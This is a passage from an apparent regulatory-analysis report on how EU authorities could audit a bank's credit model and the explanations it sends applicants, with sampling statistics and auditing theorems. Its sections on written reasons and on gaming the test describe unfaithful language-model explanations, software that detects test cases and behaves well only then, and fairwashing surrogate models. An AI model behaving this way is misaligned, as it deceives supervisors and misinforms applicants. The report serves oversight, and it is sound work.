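Section 2 includes Articles 13 and 14 but not the applicant's right in Article 86, so a suspicion that the bank sends applicants false explanations is not enough by itself. The authority would have to connect the suspicion to a requirement in that section, for example by arguing that the provider's instructions misdescribe the explanation function. Because of the second condition, an authority should also keep careful records of inconclusive tests, which it may need to justify its request.

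For a neural network, the source code may also be less informative than the weights. The code can be a few hundred lines that define the layers, while the weights contain the learned behaviour. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, so a provider could argue that they are neither documentation nor source code. The authority's best answer would probably be that the weights are part of the product and that it may take samples of products.

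The AI Office has clearer powers over the systems it supervises than national authorities have over theirs. Under Article 75a, added in 2026, it can order a company to give access to a system and explain it, question staff during an inspection, and appoint outside experts. Article 74 has no equivalent list for national authorities, so they may have to rely on national law for some of these powers.

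### A test procedure for the bank's credit model

The following procedure combines methods from the earlier cases and the proposals above. It is not official, and a supervisor would have to adapt it.

| Claim | What the authority does | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Documented accuracy | Scores loans that the provider has never seen and compares the results with actual defaults | A default rate outside the margin of error |
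| "With €300 more a month, you would have been approved" | Adds €300 and changes nothing else | The model still refuses |
| Reasons written by a language model | Runs the same file with and without a planted cue | The cue changes the result and the text doesn't mention it |
| A mechanism inside the model | Has the provider register a predicted effect, then picks the cases and changes the component | The effect differs from the prediction, or changing a random component does the same |
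| The explanation helps its recipients | Shows it to a random half of them and asks everyone to predict outputs or find planted errors | The half with the explanation does no better |
| Stated limits, such as "unsuitable for mortgages" | Submits a mortgage application | The model returns an ordinary score without a warning |

**Accuracy.** Suppose the instructions state that 12 of 100 applicants with scores below 40 defaulted within two years. If that rate is correct, about 95 of 100 samples of 400 such applicants will show a default rate between about 9 and 15 percent, so a rate of 20 percent would be strong evidence against the provider's figure. Finding 400 such applicants is difficult because the bank refuses most people with low scores and never learns whether they would have repaid. The authority could use loans at least two years old that this bank or others granted under an older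 scoring system, as long as the provider had no access to the records.

**Counterfactuals.** The authority should use letters that the bank has already sent, because the bank might write more careful ones for a test. It should also try a smaller rise in income than the one the letter says would have led to approval. If an extra €100 would have been enough, the letter is literally true but implies that the applicant needed a larger pay rise than they did. The authority should then change something the letter doesn't mention, such as the applicant's postcode. If that also turns the refusal into an approval, the bank has given the more respectable explanation and left out another that is also true.

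Feature weights can be tested this way only if the provider sets the calculation method and the baseline in advance. The authority could then recalculate the weights and check whether replacing the highest-ranked inputs with baseline values changes the score more than replacing other inputs does.

**Written reasons.** This test matters only if a language model does part of the work, such as reading bank statements or writing the letters. A realistic cue would be an email in the applicant's file in which a branch manager says they expect a refusal. Only pairs of runs in which the cue changes the result count, so if it changes one result in five, the authority needs 295 pairs to obtain 59 usable ones.

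**Mechanisms.** A provider might claim that its credit model combines debts and late payments into an internal measure of financial strain. Before the test, it could register a prediction that switching off the component that computes this measure will raise the scores of heavily indebted applicants by 8 to 12 points and change other scores by less than 2. Registering the prediction prevents the provider from reinterpreting its claim after seeing the result. The authority can skip this test for most credit models, because their providers make no such claims.

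Credit officers should test what the provider tells the bank, and laypeople should test the letters. If 40 percent of people find a planted error without the explanation, the authority needs about 97 people in each group to detect a rise to 60 percent with it. This assumes one case per person, a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement. More detail won't necessarily help. Phillips and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people predicted a model's outputs better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the extra information overwhelmed them.

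### How many explanations to test

The authority can't check every letter, but it can draw a random sample. Suppose a share *p* of all the bank's explanations is false. The chance that *n* randomly chosen explanations all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an authority checks 59 explanations and all of them pass, it can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of explanations are false. If 5 percent were false, the chance of 59 passing in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. With 58 the chance would be 5.1 percent, so 59 is the smallest number that gives this confidence.

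This is a harsh test for a bank that makes only occasional mistakes. If 1 percent of its explanations are false, it will still fail 45 percent of the time. The authority could instead test 93 explanations and allow one failure. If 5 percent are false, the chance of at most one failure is

0.95⁹³ + 93 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹² = 0.04998

which is just under 5 percent, so the conclusion is the same. The bank with 1 percent false explanations now passes 76 percent of the time.

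The authority has to choose between the two plans before it starts. If it tests 59 explanations and extends the sample to 93 whenever it finds one failure, a bank with 5 percent false explanations passes 7.5 percent of the time.

"Fewer than 5 percent" may still be many people. A bank that sends 20,000 refusals a year could pass and have misinformed almost 1,000 applicants. Stricter limits need much larger samples:

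| Largest share of false explanations to be ruled out | Sample needed if all must pass |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Rare failures also tend to be concentrated in particular groups. Suppose 4 percent of refused applicants are over 65, and all of their explanations are false while everyone else's are true. A random sample of 59 explanations will include none from applicants over 65 in about 9 of 100 cases, and the bank will then pass. An authority concerned about older applicants should therefore draw 59 explanations from that group alone.

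The calculation also assumes that the test detects every false explanation. If it detects only 70 percent of them, 59 passes show that fewer than about 7 percent of the explanations are false, because 5 / 0.7 is 7.1.

These numbers don't apply to failures that somebody has hidden on purpose. The formula works only if the sample fairly represents what the bank normally does. If the software can recognise a test and behave well during it, it will pass at any sample size, whether the supervisor tests 59 explanations or 2,995.

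### What an auditor can't check from decisions alone

The tests so far assume that the authority can submit its own applications. A consumer association usually can't, so it can only collect the decisions and explanations its members have received and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) proves that this can require a very large number of cases.

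They describe a local explanation as a pair (R, g). R is a region of similar applicants, and g is a simple rule that is supposed to predict the model's decisions in that region. An example would be "applicants aged 30 to 35 who earn less than €25,000 and have missed a payment are refused". Anchors produces explanations of this form, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that LIME and gradient-based methods do so implicitly. The error of an explanation is the share of people in its region for whom the rule is wrong:

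L = Pr[ g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ in R ]

where *f* is the model. The auditor chooses a tolerable error γ, such as 10 percent, and wants to estimate how many explanations exceed it.

The difficulty depends on λ, the share of all applicants who fall into the smallest region. The theorem states that an auditor who receives no more than

n = c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

cases can fail badly. Here ε is the larger of the two margins of error that the auditor accepts, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For any auditing method, there is then some model and some way of explaining it for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. For small ε, the number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/λ.

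An auditor can judge a rule about a region only by looking at other people in it. If a region contains one applicant in 100,000, the auditor needs 5.9 million applications on average to find 59 people there. A bank with 20,000 refusals a year won't produce that many in a lifetime.

The audit is feasible when regions are large, and a second theorem gives a method for which the amount of data needed also grows as 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors can give auditable explanations for tables with few columns, but regions tend to become tiny when a model has many inputs. In their example, with data on three concentric spheres in *d* dimensions, a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 inputs, that maximum is less than one case in a billion.

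The theorem has several assumptions:

- The model gives only two answers, such as approve and refuse.
- The auditor sees randomly drawn cases and can't choose any.
- The data don't pile up on identical cases, which holds if at least one input, such as exact income, varies continuously.
- The auditor wants a fairly precise estimate, with both margins below 1/48, and γ is below one third.
- The smallest region is very small compared with the margins.

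The theorem is also a worst-case result. Every auditor with too little data fails on some model, but the bank's model may be easier to audit. The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, because SHAP values don't define a region or a rule.

In the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, the expert wanted CK to see a list of other customers' scores. Such a list can still work, because it tests one formula that applies to everyone. It would be of little use if each customer received a separate explanation of a model with hundreds of inputs.

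Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect that an auditor with more access could overcome the problem, but they leave open which kind of access is needed. The ability to choose inputs seems to matter most. An authority that can query the model can create 59 applicants inside the region and run the model on them, however rare such people are. It can use the training data, which Article 74 entitles it to see, to make these applicants realistic. Testing a counterfactual takes only one query. The authority could even verify a rule for the whole region without sampling if it had the full specification of a small decision tree.

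The bank can also make its explanations look better by shrinking the region each one covers. A rule that covers only the applicant is always correct, but it gives no information beyond the decision itself. An authority that measures errors should therefore also check how many people each explanation covers. Even a rule with few errors and a large region can mislead, for instance if it uses a harmless input that is correlated with the one the model relies on.

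The theorem may also help an authority in a legal dispute over access to source code. The authority has to show that checks based on the provider's data and documents are exhausted or insufficient, and a proof that records of past decisions can't settle the matter would support its request.

### Gaming the test

A bank that knows how the supervisor will test its explanations can prepare for the test, and much of this preparation is welcome. If the bank runs every counterfactual through its model before it sends the letter, it will pass, and the letters its customers receive will be accurate.

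Other preparation defeats the purpose. One example is the detector that Slack and colleagues built, which switched to a harmless rule for artificial cases. Phillips and colleagues describe another, called fairwashing, from work by Aïvodji and colleagues. The provider trains simple models that imitate the real one but treat people more fairly, and presents them as the explanation. Such a model might agree with 95 percent of the bank's decisions, and the other 5 percent might be mostly older applicants whom the real model refused. An authority should therefore check whom the disagreements affect instead of accepting the average agreement.

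Realistic test cases are the best protection against detectors, especially if the authority chooses them itself and runs them without notice. Its power to obtain samples under a cover identity might let it send fictitious applicants to the bank. But the regulation was written for products that an inspector can buy, so national law would probably have to settle whether that power covers loan applications.

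### Is the tested model the one in use?

The copy that the authority receives may differ from the system that decides on loans. This can happen without fraud, for example if the bank has installed an update, changed the approval threshold or added its own rule that is applied after the score.

The authority can find many such differences by running logged applications through its copy and comparing the decisions with those in the bank's records. Because no person has to judge the results, a sample of 2,995 is practical. If all of them match, the two systems very probably differ in fewer than one in 1,000 such cases. With a language model, the authority would have to run each case several times and compare how often each answer occurs.

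A replay covers only applications like those in the log. A dishonest provider could supply a copy that reproduces past decisions but treats altered applications differently from the live system, so the authority should repeat some of the counterfactual tests on the live system.

A successful test also goes out of date. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that current guidelines don't make clear what counts as a change to an AI model, and some models update automatically as new data arrive. One practical rule would require the bank to rerun a fixed set of applications every month and report when more than an agreed number of decisions change. The authority would then decide whether to repeat the full test.

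The bank may need its supplier's help for all of this. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they use, because third parties had supplied the models. American guidance lets a bank rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparisons with other models in such cases, while the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for purpose if the bank doesn't fully understand it. The American approach fits the procedure above better, because a bank can run most of the procedure's tests by querying the model, without understanding its internals.

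### Cost and expertise

Querying a credit model costs almost nothing, but the trial with recipients is more expensive. Paying 194 people €40 each for an hour would cost €7,760, not including the work of designing the cases and analysing the results. Mechanistic tests will probably cost the most, because they need specialists and access to the weights.

Under Regulation 2019/1020, member states may let their authorities reclaim the costs of testing from a company that has not complied. The authority pays when a bank passes, which encourages it to test banks it already suspects. This is sensible for finding violations but a poor way to estimate how common false explanations are among all banks.

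Authorities could share some of the testing. The same regulation allows the European Commission to designate Union testing facilities, which test products at the request of national authorities and develop new methods. If one company sells its scoring model to banks in 20 countries, a facility could check the documented accuracy and the mechanistic claims once. National authorities would still have to test the letters, because each bank sets its own thresholds and wording.

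Supervisors may find expertise harder to get than money. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that even models considered interpretable can be hard to understand, and that training supervisors to assess explanations will be "no trivial task". Damen and colleagues, who work at the consultancy Protiviti, expect internal auditors to need outside experts as well. Hummel and colleagues used a team of five to analyse a single clinical system, including a former appeals court judge, software engineers and a professor of information systems. A financial supervisor can't assemble such a team for every model. It could start with replays and counterfactual tests, which a programmer can automate without knowing how SHAP works, and call in specialists when the results don't make sense.
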